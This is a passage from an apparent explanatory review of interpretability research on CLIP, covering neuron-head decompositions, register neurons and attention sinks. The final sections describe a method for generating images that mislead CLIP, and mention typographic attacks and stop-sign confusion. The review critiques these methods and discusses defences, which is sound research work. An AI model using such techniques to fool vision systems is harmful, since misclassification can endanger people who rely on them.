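### A network with one attention layer

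A ResNet is a stack of convolutional blocks. Each block computes an output for every position in the image and adds it to the block's input, much as a transformer block adds to the residual stream. CLIP-ResNet applies a ReLU directly after each addition, as shown in the copy of CLIP's code in the Python library Backprop. A ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

The ReLU stops the embedding from being a simple sum over blocks. Suppose a channel holds 2 at some position, and the next two blocks add −5 and then 4. Without the ReLU, the result would be 1, the sum of all three numbers. With the ReLU, the −3 after the first block becomes 0, and the final value is 4. The first block's −5 lowered the channel's value by only 2. Because a block's effect depends on the value already in the channel, Bu and Gandelsman decompose only the output of the last block.

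The main experiments use RN50x16, the second largest of the five CLIP-ResNets. It takes images of 384 by 384 pixels and shrinks each side by a factor of 32, which leaves a grid of 144 positions. Each position has 3,072 channels, which are the neurons. Each block applies its final ReLU after adding the skip connection, so a channel's activation includes what earlier blocks passed along. This makes it more like one coordinate of a residual stream than a hidden unit of an MLP, which is what a neuron is in CLIP-ViT.

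An ordinary ResNet would now average the 144 positions. Radford and colleagues replaced the average with attention pooling, a single attention layer that has 48 heads in RN50x16. It creates a class token by averaging the 144 position vectors, then adds a learned position vector to each of the 145 tokens. The class token supplies the query, and the heads' combined output for the class token is the image embedding:

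$$\text{embedding}(I)=\sum_{n=1}^{3072}\;\sum_{h=1}^{48}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{144}\alpha_i^{h}(I)\,z_i^{n}(I)\right]w^{n,h}$$

Here z is the value of neuron n at token i (its activation plus the learned position term), α is the weight that head h gives to that token, and w is the row of the head's OV matrix for that neuron. The formula leaves out the layer's bias terms, which add the same vector to every embedding because the attention weights sum to 1.

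Each term of the double sum is the contribution of one neuron-head pair. A neuron's 48 terms add up to its second-order effect, which captures more of the neuron's influence here than in CLIP-ViT. Nothing bypasses the pooling layer, so the neuron has no direct effect, and there are no neurons or heads after that layer through which it could act. The formula misses only the neuron's effect on where the heads attend, which is strong for a few register neurons. The contributions of all pairs add up to the whole embedding, apart from the constant, whereas the second-order effects of one CLIP-ViT layer make up only part of it.

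### One direction per pair, several per neuron

Bu and Gandelsman recorded every pair's contribution on 1,000 images from ImageNet's test set. As in the CLIP-ViT test, they computed a main direction for each pair and rebuilt the embeddings of ImageNet's validation images from these directions. Here, they computed each direction from the pair's 50 largest contributions. They repeated this for whole neurons, with one to four directions per neuron. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in percent.

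| Directions used | RN50x16 | RN50x64 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 70.7 | 73.9 |
| One per neuron-head pair | 70.7 | 73.9 |
| One per neuron | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Two per neuron | 69.0 | 72.8 |
| Three per neuron | 69.7 | 73.3 |
| Four per neuron | 70.0 | not reported |

The result for pairs follows from the algebra because each pair's vector w is fixed. A lower accuracy would only have meant a mistake in the code, though Bu and Gandelsman present the result as a finding.

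Approximating a whole neuron's effect with one direction lowers the embedding's accuracy by 3.8 points, evidently because the neuron's 48 bracketed numbers don't rise and fall together closely enough. A second direction recovers most of the loss, so the 48 vectors don't seem to point in 48 very different directions, at least as far as ImageNet's classes are concerned.

This differs from CLIP-ViT, where Gandelsman and colleagues found a negligible loss with one direction per neuron, but it may not reflect a difference between the architectures.

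The CLIP-ViT test replaced the effects of one layer at a time and left the rest of the embedding intact, while the CLIP-ResNet test replaced everything at once. Reporting the variance explained by each CLIP-ResNet neuron's first direction would allow a fairer comparison with the 48.2% measured in CLIP-ViT.

Using one direction per pair also requires 147,456 coefficients to describe each image's embedding. Using four directions per neuron requires 12,288, a twelfth as many, and loses only 0.7 points.

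The single direction is also not special to neurons, because with the attention weights held fixed, any fixed way of splitting a head's input gives parts that each stay on one line. Gentile and colleagues split the OV matrices of CLIP-ViT's heads by singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions that together reproduce a matrix. Each head in RN50x16 reduces its input to 64 numbers, so the same technique would rebuild the embedding exactly from at most 64 directions per head, or 3,072 in all. The case for using neuron-head pairs therefore depends on how few of them matter and how easy they are to interpret.

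### How many pairs matter

To see how few neuron-head pairs CLIP-ResNet needs, Bu and Gandelsman ranked the pairs by the size of their largest contributions. They kept the top 20% and replaced the rest with their averages, using the same set of pairs for every image. Accuracy fell by about 5 points. Keeping the top 20% of whole neurons instead lowered it by about 25 points. At 10%, accuracy was nearly 38 points higher with pairs than with whole neurons.

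Both tests keep almost the same number of neuron-head pairs. A fifth of the neurons is 614, which with 48 heads each makes 29,472 pairs, compared with 29,491 in the other test. Choosing whole neurons means taking pairs in blocks of 48, so choosing pairs individually should do at least as well if the ranking is good. As expected, it did better, and the size of the gap suggests that the important pairs are scattered over many neurons. They could still be concentrated in a few heads, in which case keeping whole heads might work about as well. Counting the selected pairs by head would help to settle this.

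The sparsity in CLIP-ResNet comes from a fixed set of neuron-head pairs that accounts for most of the neurons' effect across the whole dataset. In CLIP-ViT, each neuron mattered on only a small share of images, and the important neurons varied from image to image. The CLIP-ResNet set is still too large to inspect by hand, with almost ten times as many pairs as there are neurons.

Bu and Gandelsman also used orthogonal matching pursuit to approximate each direction with a weighted sum of words from a pool of 30,000 common English words. With 64 words per pair, accuracy was higher than the neuron baseline. The comparison favours pairs, partly because the neuron baseline approximates a single direction per neuron, which reaches only 66.9% accuracy even without the word approximation. Pairs also use far more word weights, since 64 words for each of 48 pairs makes 3,072 per neuron.

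The lack of a random control matters here too, because the best-aligned 64 of 30,000 random directions would capture about half of a vector's squared length in this model's 768-dimensional space, by the same rough calculation as for CLIP-ViT.

### The butterfly neuron

Bu and Gandelsman compare the top images and top words of three neuron-head pairs with those of the corresponding neurons. They chose neuron #624 with head 21 because its direction is more similar to the text "butterfly" than any other pair's. They took the other two from four pairs drawn at random.

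| Neuron and head | Theme of the top images | Top words for the neuron | Top words for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| #624, head 21 | Butterflies (neuron); butterfly clothing (pair) | + wings; + butterfly; + kite | + butterfly; − roses; + grizzlies |
| #2384, head 35 | Routers | + kobe; − alfa; + redmond | + routers; − tutorials; − spur |
| #1300, head 46 | People | + smileys; + masterpieces; + affiliated | + cnn; − cto; − varsity |

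Splitting the effect of neuron #2384 by attention head clearly improves its label. "Routers" is first in the list for the neuron-head pair, while the closest entry in the neuron's own list is Redmond, the home of Microsoft. For #1300, a reader would not guess "people" from either list.

The images to which neuron #624 contributes most show butterflies, while those to which its pair with head 21 contributes most show butterfly clothing. But the pair's labels include no word for clothing, and the pair's direction is much more similar to "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing".

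The formula can explain this, because the pair's contribution to the image embedding lies along the same line whether a photograph shows a printed shirt or a real butterfly. All 48 of the neuron's pairs also share its activations, so any difference between their image rankings must come from where the heads attend.

Suppose the neuron has an activation of 5 on one patch of a shirt in one photograph and on one patch of a real butterfly in another, and 0 elsewhere. If head 21 gives the shirt patch a weight of 0.3 and the butterfly patch a weight of 0.05, the pair contributes 1.5 times its vector to the first embedding and 0.25 times to the second (ignoring the class token and the position terms). Shirts would then top the pair's ranking even if the vector represented only "butterfly". Comparing head 21's attention weights on the two kinds of photograph would test whether this happens.

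If the explanation is right, "butterfly clothing" describes the images for which the pair contributes, while "butterfly" describes what it contributes. Treating the first label as a description of the pair's effect could therefore be misleading, because the pair may not raise the score of "shirt".

Because text labels miss these sub-concepts, Bu and Gandelsman looked for more of them in images. They randomly picked six neurons from a pool of thirty whose directions closely matched an English word. ChatGPT compared each neuron-head pair's top images with the whole neuron's, decided whether the pair stood for a sub-concept, and described it. The researchers then inspected about five of the 48 pairs for each neuron and found several sub-concepts in each of the six neurons.

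That shows sub-concepts exist, but not how common they are. The pool contained only neurons that already had a good one-word match, and the researchers used ChatGPT's descriptions to help choose which pairs to look at. With 48 sets of images per neuron, some sets would probably seem to share a narrower theme by chance. Giving ChatGPT random subsets of the neuron's strongest images would show how often that happens.

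Some concepts may not be represented by any single neuron. When researchers at OpenAI studied whole neurons in RN50x4 in 2021, they noticed that CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, but they never found a San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the information was in a direction across many neurons, or in some more complicated structure. Splitting neurons into smaller parts might not reveal it.

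### Measuring how mixed the pairs are

Even the chosen examples contain images that don't fit, such as the sixth image for the butterfly pair and the ninth for the router pair. To compare mixing more systematically, Bu and Gandelsman took the ten images with the largest contributions for each neuron and each pair, scaled their image embeddings to unit length, and calculated the inertia. This is a standard measure of how tightly points cluster, usually defined as the sum of their squared distances from their average. For ten unit-length embeddings e, it simplifies to

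$$\text{inertia}=\sum_{j=1}^{10}\lVert e_j-\bar e\rVert^2=9\,(1-\bar c)$$

where c̄ is the average cosine similarity between two different images in the set. Ten identical images score 0, and ten images with an average similarity of zero score 9. Lower inertia should mean that the images have more in common, and so that the neuron or pair mixes fewer concepts.

People's judgments agree fairly well with a related score, which is also based on the similarity of the images that activate a unit. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), participants saw two sets of images and chose the more uniform one. Their choices matched the score 79% of the time overall, but only 55.7% of the time when the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1 (the best units shown scored 0.9). Small differences in inertia may be just as uninformative.

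CLIP also places the embeddings of unrelated images close together. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, measured an average cosine similarity of 0.52 between images in CLIP ViT-B/32, compared with 0.07 in DINOv3, a model trained on images alone. At those averages, ten random images would have an inertia of about 4.3 in CLIP and 8.4 in DINOv3. The paper also shows CLIP-based units that score well although their top images are visibly diverse. Low inertia in CLIP's space is therefore weaker evidence of a single concept than it seems. The figure for RN50x16 may differ, and this crowding affects neurons and pairs alike, so it doesn't rule out comparing them.

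Bu and Gandelsman report that far more neuron-head pairs than neurons have low inertia, but there are also 48 times as many pairs. If 5% of each had low inertia, that would be 154 neurons and 7,373 pairs, even if a typical pair were no different from a typical neuron. The larger number does give someone looking for a unit that doesn't mix concepts more to choose from. Whether pairs are less mixed on average depends on the percentages, and Bu and Gandelsman stress that many pairs still mix concepts.

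The sample is also too small for narrow concepts. The top images for CLIP-ViT's neurons had the same problem, but it is worse here because there is about one image per ImageNet class instead of five. Even a pair that responded only to routers would look mixed, and one that responded only to butterfly clothing would look more mixed still. Inertia could therefore penalise the sub-concepts that splitting by head is supposed to uncover.

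Bu and Gandelsman limited the sample because so many pairs take a lot of memory. Each pair's vector is fixed, so a replication could store the vectors once and then save one number per pair for each image instead of 768. A thousand images would need about 0.6 gigabytes at ordinary precision, so a much larger sample should be manageable.

### Tracking cars across the years

Bu and Gandelsman also use the pairs to track how a collection of images changes over time. They follow a test that Bhalla and colleagues devised for SpLiCE, using Stanford Cars, a dataset of photographs of cars from 1991 to 2012, labelled by make and year. They check whether CLIP's internals reflect the yearly changes in the shares of yellow cars and of convertibles.

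For each concept, they selected the five pairs whose directions were most similar to the word. They divided the size of those pairs' contributions by the size of the image embedding, and compared the result for each year with the true share of yellow cars or convertibles. The two followed similar trends, with an average correlation of 0.85 for "yellow" and 0.71 for "convertible".

It isn't clear what these correlations measure. Bu and Gandelsman describe them as point-biserial correlations between the two proportions, averaged over the "applicable years". But a point-biserial correlation relates a yes-or-no variable to a numerical one, and both proportions are numerical. Most likely, they correlated each photograph's label with its score separately for each year that had both yellow and non-yellow cars, then averaged the results. If so, 0.85 is good evidence that five pairs can pick out yellow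 cars within a year, but the evidence that they track changes between years is the visual match between the curves.

The test covers only two concepts, both taken from the earlier study, on one dataset. Bhalla and colleagues had already found that SpLiCE's word weights generally followed the same two trends, including a rise in brightly coloured sports cars in the early 2000s. An even simpler baseline would be the similarity between each image embedding and the word "yellow", which also takes a single run of the encoder per image. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether splitting neurons by head helps with this task.

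The scores also have no natural unit, as Bhalla and colleagues note of their own scores. A rise suggests that yellow cars have become more common, but converting it into a percentage requires some labelled photographs.

A more ambitious use would be to check all the pairs at once for changes nobody thought to look for. This would take little extra compute, because every pair's contribution comes from the same run of the encoder. The hard part would be separating real changes from chance. With 147,456 pairs and the usual 5% significance threshold, about 7,400 would appear to change between two years even if none had.

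## Neurons that change where later heads attend

The second-order formula holds attention weights fixed, so it leaves out any effect a neuron has on which tokens a later head attends to. Nobody has measured this effect for most of CLIP's neurons. In one OpenCLIP model, though, ten neurons affect attention so strongly that setting their activations to zero lowers accuracy by nearly 16 points.

### From a neuron to an attention weight

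If q is the class token's query and k_i is the key of token i, a head in ViT-B/32 gives that token the attention weight

$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=0}^{49}e^{s_j}},\qquad s_i=\frac{q\cdot k_i}{\sqrt{64}}$$

An earlier neuron shifts a key or the query by a fixed vector times its activation (leaving normalisation aside), but the resulting changes in attention don't add up across neurons. Suppose the scores for 50 tokens are all equal, so each token has a weight of 0.02. A neuron that raises one patch's score by 3 lifts its weight to 0.29. A second neuron with the same effect on the score lifts the weight to 0.89, and a third to 0.99. The increases are 0.27, 0.60 and 0.10, even though each neuron changes the score by the same amount. Removing any one of the three neurons lowers the weight by only 0.10, while removing all three lowers it by 0.97.

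Two neurons can also have an effect together that neither has alone, because the attention score is a product of the query and the key. If the query and a key are both zero along some direction, adding 3 to the query or 4 to the key in that direction doesn't change their dot product, but doing both raises it by 12.

A change in attention also affects what the head carries from other neurons. Let v be a token's vector after multiplication by the OV matrix, and let primes mark the values with the neuron removed. The change in the head's output then splits exactly into two parts:

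$$\sum_i \alpha_i v_i-\sum_i \alpha'_i v'_i=\sum_i \alpha_i\,(v_i-v'_i)+\sum_i(\alpha_i-\alpha'_i)\,v'_i$$

When a neuron changes where a later head attends, its effect on the head's output has two parts. The first is the content that the neuron wrote, which the second-order formula counts. The second is content from other components, which the head now carries in different proportions. If a neuron steers a head toward a snowy patch, the formula attributes the information about snow to whichever components wrote it there. The second part can also point in a different direction for every image, so no single vector describes it.

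### High-norm tokens and trained registers

The clearest cases of neurons changing attention came from research on unusually long token vectors in vision transformers. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that many of these models produce a few patch tokens with vectors about ten times as long as the others. In the largest DINOv2 model, which learned from images without captions, 2.37% of tokens were this long. These long tokens mostly lie on plain background, yet the class token attends to them heavily. Researchers call a token that draws this much attention an attention sink.

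Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single tokens to find out what high-norm tokens contain. The classifiers identified a normal token's position in the image 41.7% of the time, but a high-norm token's only 22.8% of the time. High-norm tokens were much better for classifying the whole image, with 79.1% accuracy on a dataset of aircraft compared with 17.1% for normal tokens. The gap was much smaller on ImageNet (69.0% against 65.8%). The researchers concluded that large models reuse uninformative patches to store and process information about the whole image.

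To remove the high-norm patches, they trained models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any patch. The high-norm patches disappeared from all three types of model, including OpenCLIP. For DINOv2, the success rate of a method that locates objects without labels rose from 35.3% to 55.4% on one dataset. For OpenCLIP it fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%, and zero-shot accuracy barely changed.

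### Finding and moving register neurons

Retraining a model takes a lot of compute and doesn't explain where the long vectors come from. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced them to a few neurons, mainly in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the long vectors appeared after the MLP block of layer 6, followed by heavy attention to them.

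To find the neurons responsible, they marked every token with a norm above 75 and averaged each neuron's activation on those tokens. From layers 0 to 5, they kept the ten neurons with the highest averages, out of the model's 36,864 neurons. In DINOv2's ViT-L/14, they used 45 neurons from layers up to 17.

To test whether register neurons create the high-norm tokens or only activate strongly on them, the researchers copied each neuron's highest activation to a randomly chosen patch and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The chosen patch became the high-norm token and drew the heavy attention in the last layer. The same procedure failed with randomly chosen neurons, even when the researchers gave them the register neurons' activation values. The effect therefore depends on the register neurons' write vectors, which have unusually large entries in the same few coordinates.

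Layer normalisation probably helps to turn a token with a large norm into an attention sink. For example, if a token has 767 entries of about 1 or −1 and one entry of 100, its standard deviation is about 3.7, so normalisation shrinks the ordinary entries to about a quarter of their size and the large one to about 27. The token's key would then be similar whatever the patch showed. The second-order formula divides by the same standard deviation, so a register neuron would also shrink the effects of all other neurons that write to that patch.

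Jiang and colleagues used this masking against typographic attacks, in which written words in a photograph make CLIP misclassify the object. Moving the high norms onto the patches with text cut the attack's success rate from 50.5% to 7.5%. When the text was blanked out in the image itself, the rate was 7.6%.

### Adding a register without retraining

The same intervention can move the high norms out of the image tokens. Jiang and colleagues added one extra token, initially all zeros, and copied the register neurons' highest activations to it. This "test-time register" took on the high norms, and the stray bright spots disappeared from the attention maps. The table shows the effect on several tasks, in percent.

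| Task | OpenCLIP | With test-time register | DINOv2 | With test-time register | With trained registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, linear classifier | 77.4 | 77.5 | 86.3 | 86.3 | 86.7 |
| Scene segmentation, linear classifier (mean IoU) | 40.2 | 40.3 | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Separating object from background by attention (mean IoU) | 34.7 | 40.0 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 33.9 |
| Locating objects without labels (VOC 2007) | 30.8 | 30.9 | 32.2 | 53.8 | 56.2 |

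Intersection over union (IoU) is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover. The gains are large only for tasks that depend on clean maps, and even there they aren't uniform. OpenCLIP's attention maps overlapped better with the objects, but the share of correctly labelled pixels fell from 76.0% to 74.2%. Zero-shot accuracy stayed at 71.3% for ViT-B/16 and 76.4% for ViT-L/14.

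Setting the ten neurons' activations to zero was much more harmful, lowering ViT-B/16's accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%. The researchers then gave every attention head an extra key and value, set to the test-time register's averages over 1,000 images. Accuracy returned to 71.3%, although the extra key and value were the same for every image.

The heads therefore need something to attend to in order to tell ImageNet's classes apart, but it doesn't have to contain information about the image. A likely reason is that a head's attention weights must add up to 1. If a sink takes 0.6 of a head's attention and contributes almost nothing, removing it multiplies all the other weights by 2.5, and the head adds far more patch content to the class token than it did in training.

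The second-order formula could miss these neurons almost entirely. According to Jiang and colleagues, Darcet and colleagues suggested that OpenCLIP's high-norm vectors lie in directions that the heads' value matrices discard. If so, a register neuron's second-order effect would be close to zero, because the OV matrix includes the value matrix. Nobody has published these effects for the ten neurons, though they would be easy to calculate. The mechanism is also somewhat uncertain, because the extra value vector might restore a constant that the model needs. Setting that vector to zero while keeping the extra key would test whether attention weights alone explain the recovery.

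Text descriptions would also be misleading here, because matching pursuit returns a list of words for any direction, including that of a neuron that mainly creates a sink. Jiang and colleagues similarly point out that methods that match activations to image features can't discover a role that doesn't depend on the image.

### Which models need registers

Darcet and colleagues linked high-norm tokens to model size because only the three largest DINOv2 models had them. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, found that size alone doesn't determine whether a model has them. OpenCLIP's base model had at least as many high-norm tokens as its much larger "huge" model, while the small and base DINOv2 models had none.

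They also found that DINOv2-L has bright spots in its attention maps without matching high norms in its output, and concluded that the two phenomena are distinct. Jiang and colleagues noticed that the longest vectors in this model shrink in the last layer, so they measured norms one layer earlier. The last layer's heads attend to those earlier vectors, so the bright spots may well have been high-norm tokens at that point, which would be a simpler explanation.

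Removing high norms doesn't fix everything that registers were supposed to fix. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, checked how often the patch most similar to the class token lay on the photograph's main object. It did in 39.8% of images for OpenCLIP's vision transformer without registers, 37.6% with registers, and 53.9% for OpenCLIP's ResNet. They blame "lazy aggregation", in which training on image-level labels or captions lets the model spread information about the object into the background. In a vision transformer trained on labels, limiting attention to small windows raised this rate from 50.1% to 59.8% but lowered classification accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%.

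Registers improve ordinary classification only slightly. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports that the same outlier tokens appear in large-scale CLIP training and that adding registers raises image accuracy by 0.3%.

### What register tokens carry

Register tokens contain information about the image. A linear classifier using only DINOv2's test-time register reached 84.5% on ImageNet, close to the class token's 85.6%. But Baxevanakis and colleagues found that adding trained registers to a classifier that already used the class token and the average patch brought no clear improvement, so most of this information is probably redundant.

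Registers add some information about an image's overall appearance. Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, used linear models to predict an image's average colour from DINOv2's tokens. With all the patch tokens, the models explained 57% of the variance, and adding four trained registers raised this to 66%. A decoder that rebuilt images from the registers alone recovered some colour and texture but lost most objects and their layout.

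In *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for OpenCLIP, though on weaker evidence. They treat the numbers in a token's vector as a signal and find that it varies more smoothly for registers than for other tokens. But smoothness across a vector's coordinates needn't correspond to smooth regions in an image, and it correlated only moderately with a measure taken from the pixels.

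The two roles may even belong to different tokens. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that in image generators, the registers with the highest norms act as sinks and contain little information about the image, while those with moderate norms encode varied information about it. For CLIP, the constant key and value show that a register can contain information that the model doesn't need for classification.

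### The last token in CLIP-ResNet

Bu and Gandelsman found that CLIP-ResNet also has an attention sink, but its position is fixed. The class token always attends heavily to the last image token, which is the bottom-right corner of the grid. None of the input tokens had the outlying values seen in vision transformers, so the researchers couldn't search for register neurons in the same way. Instead, they zeroed each neuron in turn and measured how much the attention to the last token changed. Fewer than 18 of the neurons had a notable effect.

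The sink's fixed location suggests that the learned position vector, which is the same for every image, accounts for much of the sink and the neurons only adjust it. Bu and Gandelsman don't test this. Zeroing neurons one at a time could also miss neurons that matter only as a group, as in the example with three neurons.

Bu and Gandelsman then applied Jiang and colleagues' intervention to a segmentation method that uses the k neuron-head pairs closest to a class name. The intervention raised the score by 0.36 points at k = 100, but at higher k it made little difference or lowered the score. Raising k from 100 to 20,000 improves the score much more, from 20.0 to 26.2, so the intervention is of little practical use here. They suggest that a better way of selecting the neurons might help.

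CLIP-ResNet would be a good model for measuring how neurons affect attention because it has only one attention layer. A researcher could remove a neuron, recompute that layer, and calculate both parts of the change exactly.

### Intervening on heads and recomputing neurons

A method called HONES tests the influence in the other direction, from heads to neurons. In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) applied it to LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, two models that answer questions about images. They replaced each head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer, and selected the 25 or 30 heads whose replacement most reduced performance on a task. They then replaced the outputs of those heads one at a time and recomputed how much every neuron contributed directly to the correct answer. A neuron scored highly if its contribution dropped when important heads were disrupted.

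To check the rankings, they switched off the top 1% of neurons and measured the relative loss in performance, averaged over four tasks.

| How the neurons were chosen | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting important heads | 18.4% | 21.9% |
| Disrupting random heads | 6.9% | 11.6% |
| Without disrupting heads | 5.3% | 8.2% |
| At random | 1.2% | 2.0% |

The large gap between important and random heads in HONES is good evidence that a neuron's role depends on particular heads. But these heads come before the neuron, because replacing a head can't change the activation of a neuron in an earlier layer, and the second-order effect concerns heads that come after it. HONES also replaces a head's whole output, which doesn't separate where the head attends from what information it carries. It scores neurons by their direct effects, which vary little in CLIP. An equivalent test for CLIP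 would disrupt a neuron and recompute the attention weights of each later head.

### Neurons that suppress one another

Register neurons also influence other neurons. When Jiang and colleagues intervened only in layers 0 to 5 of OpenCLIP, the activations of neurons in layer 6 changed. The second-order formula attributes that change to the layer 6 neurons alone.

Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how neurons interact with each other, either within a layer or between layers. They give the example of a neuron that writes toward "dog" but might stay inactive when another neuron writes toward "frog". Between layers, this could happen directly if the earlier neuron's output lowers the later one's input. Within a layer, one neuron can't directly switch off another, because all the neurons in an MLP block read the token before any of them writes to it. Two of them could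 still rarely be active together if the features that activate one tend to inhibit the other.

Combining concepts in a picture may not control CLIP's output as intended. Two neurons may each push the embedding toward the wrong class on separate photographs, but a photograph containing both concepts may activate only one of them. Gandelsman and colleagues expect this suppression to make their own misleading images less effective.

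## Generated images that mislead CLIP

If a neuron writes toward two concepts, a picture of one might push CLIP toward the other. In 2021, OpenAI researchers exploited the "finance" neuron in one of their CLIP-ResNets this way. The neuron responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and by making it fire, they got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank.

Gandelsman and colleagues automate the search for such overlaps and use generative models to generate the images. They call these "semantic" adversarial images because the objects in them cause CLIP's mistake, whereas other adversarial attacks change individual pixels.

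### Choosing the words

The attack needs two classes. The true class is what the picture shows, and the wrong class is the one that CLIP should pick instead. (The paper's own labels for the two switch places in a few sentences.) The first step is to subtract one text embedding from the other:

$$v = t_{\text{wrong}} - t_{\text{true}}$$

When CLIP has only these two classes to choose from, it picks the wrong one if the image embedding has a positive dot product with v. A neuron changes this total by its coefficient x times the dot product of its main direction r and v. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore select the 100 neurons for which that dot product is largest, ignoring its sign. They then give every word j in the pool a contribution score:

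$$w_j=\sum_{n\ \text{selected}}\gamma_j^{\,n}\,\langle v, r^{\,n}\rangle$$

Here γ is the word's weight in the neuron's text decomposition. A word scores highly if it has a large weight in neurons that can do a lot to separate the two classes.

In the paper's illustration, the true class is "cat", the wrong class is "dog", and CLIP associates the word "elephant" with dogs. If only two neurons were selected, "elephant" had weights of 0.5 and 0.2 in them, and their alignments with v were 0.3 and −0.1, the word's score would be 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.2 × (−0.1) = 0.13.

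The overall sign of a main direction is arbitrary, but it doesn't affect the score. Flipping the second neuron's direction changes its weight to −0.2 and its alignment to 0.1, but their product is still −0.02.

The score can also be misleading because a negative weight and a negative alignment multiply to a positive number. A neuron with a weight of −0.5 and an alignment of −0.3 adds 0.15, as much as one with a weight of 0.5 and an alignment of 0.3. If the first neuron's large effects point along r, it pushes the embedding away from both "elephant" and "dog", so drawing an elephant is unlikely to help. A researcher could exclude such neurons by checking the sign of x on the images where each neuron has its largest effects.

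### From words to pictures

The experiments use ViT-B/32, neurons from layers 8 to 10, and the pool of 30,000 common words. The classes come from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. For each pair of classes, an automatic filter removes synonyms of the wrong class. The language model Llama 3 then uses the 25 highest-scoring words to write 50 short image descriptions, which combine the true class with objects from the word list and leave out the wrong class.

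The researchers discard any description that names the wrong class and pick ten of the rest at random. DeepFloyd IF, an image generator, generates ten images for each description, 100 in total. The researchers then remove by hand any image that shows the wrong class or lacks the true class. They run the whole experiment three times.

The results are compared with three baselines. The first uses 100 random neurons instead of the selected ones. The second uses text decompositions computed from the neurons' indirect effects. The third uses no neurons, only the words whose embeddings are most similar to v.

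The table shows how many pictures out of 100 misled CLIP when it chose between the two classes, with the standard deviation over the three runs.

| True class → wrong class | Second-order effects | Similar words | Indirect effects | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog → deer | 22.7 ± 0.5 | 3.3 ± 0.9 | 6.3 ± 4.8 | 0.3 ± 0.5 |
| Bird → frog | 8.0 ± 4.5 | 5.0 ± 2.9 | 1.0 ± 1.4 | 0.3 ± 0.5 |
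| Ship → automobile | 7.0 ± 4.5 | 1.3 ± 0.9 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 1.3 ± 1.9 |
| Ship → truck | 5.7 ± 0.9 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

For a fifth pair, horse → automobile, 5.3 ± 1.9 pictures made with the second-order words misled CLIP. The second-order words had the highest average for every pair, but the lead is clear only for dog → deer and ship → truck. Their error range overlaps with a baseline's for horse → automobile and bird → frog, and slightly for ship → automobile, where the random neurons' range reaches 3.2 and the second-order range starts at 2.5.

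Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the pictures were independent, chance alone would make a count near 22.7 vary by about 4 between runs, so the ±0.5 for dog → deer is probably luck. But the pictures aren't independent, because ten pictures share each description, so a single effective description could account for up to ten successes.

Over all three runs, the second-order words misled CLIP 130 times on the four pairs in the table, compared with 29 times for the similar words. The difference is convincing overall, although 68 of the 130 come from dog → deer. The paper doesn't report how many pictures the researchers removed, whether they replaced them, or whether they knew which method had produced each one. If they removed more pictures from some conditions than others, the counts aren't strictly comparable.

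CLIP still classified at least three-quarters of the pictures correctly, even for dog → deer. But the attack takes little compute, so someone who needed a hundred misleading pictures could generate a few thousand and keep the ones that worked.

### Did the neurons cause the mistakes?

The results show that the method finds words that help mislead CLIP, and that these work better than the baselines' words. The results also support the text decompositions, because words unrelated to a neuron's effect should have done no better than the lists from random neurons.

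But the researchers didn't switch off any neurons, so they didn't show that the selected ones cause the errors. They provide heatmaps for a few pictures, made with their 2023 method, which divides the attention heads' direct effects among image patches. In these, the added objects contribute the most to the mistake and the true object contributes the least. The heatmaps show which part of the picture is responsible, but not which neurons, because the same patches feed thousands of them.

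CLIP could make these mistakes without relying much on the selected neurons. For example, photographs of deer usually show woods or fields, so a wood in the background might make any animal look more like a deer to CLIP through thousands of small effects. Even if a few neurons are responsible, they may not be polysemantic, since a neuron for woodland scenes would have the same effect. Image generators can also draw lettering, and written words easily mislead CLIP. The true object might also be small in a crowded picture. The random baseline makes this less likely to be the full explanation, but random neurons may also supply fewer words that a generator can depict.

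The existing pictures would be enough for a direct test. For each picture that misled CLIP, a researcher could take the dot product of v with each selected neuron's second-order effect to get that neuron's exact contribution to the wrong class's lead. The researcher could then replace those effects with their averages and count how many pictures CLIP now classifies correctly. As a control, the researcher could repeat this with other sets of 100 neurons that have equally large effects.

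Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that some attacks fail because neurons suppress one another, but they present no measurements of this. A simpler explanation may be that neurons are selected without regard to how large their effects usually are. A neuron can be well aligned with v and still contribute too little to change the outcome.

They also propose using the attack to compare interpretability methods, reasoning that a better understanding of a model should lead to better attacks. The comparison with indirect effects is an example. The attack's success also depends on whether the words are easy to draw and how well the generator follows a description, so a fair comparison would have to control for both.

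The researchers acknowledge that the method could help attackers. An appendix gives examples with traffic signs, including confusion between a stop sign and a yield sign, but no success rates. A defender could run the same search first and perhaps fine-tune CLIP on the pictures with their correct labels, which the researchers leave for future work. A good test would check accuracy on ordinary photographs and on misleading pictures with objects that weren't used in fine-tuning, since CLIP might otherwise learn only specific corrections, such as not mistaking a cat pictured with an elephant for a dog.

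### Mistakes on ordinary photographs

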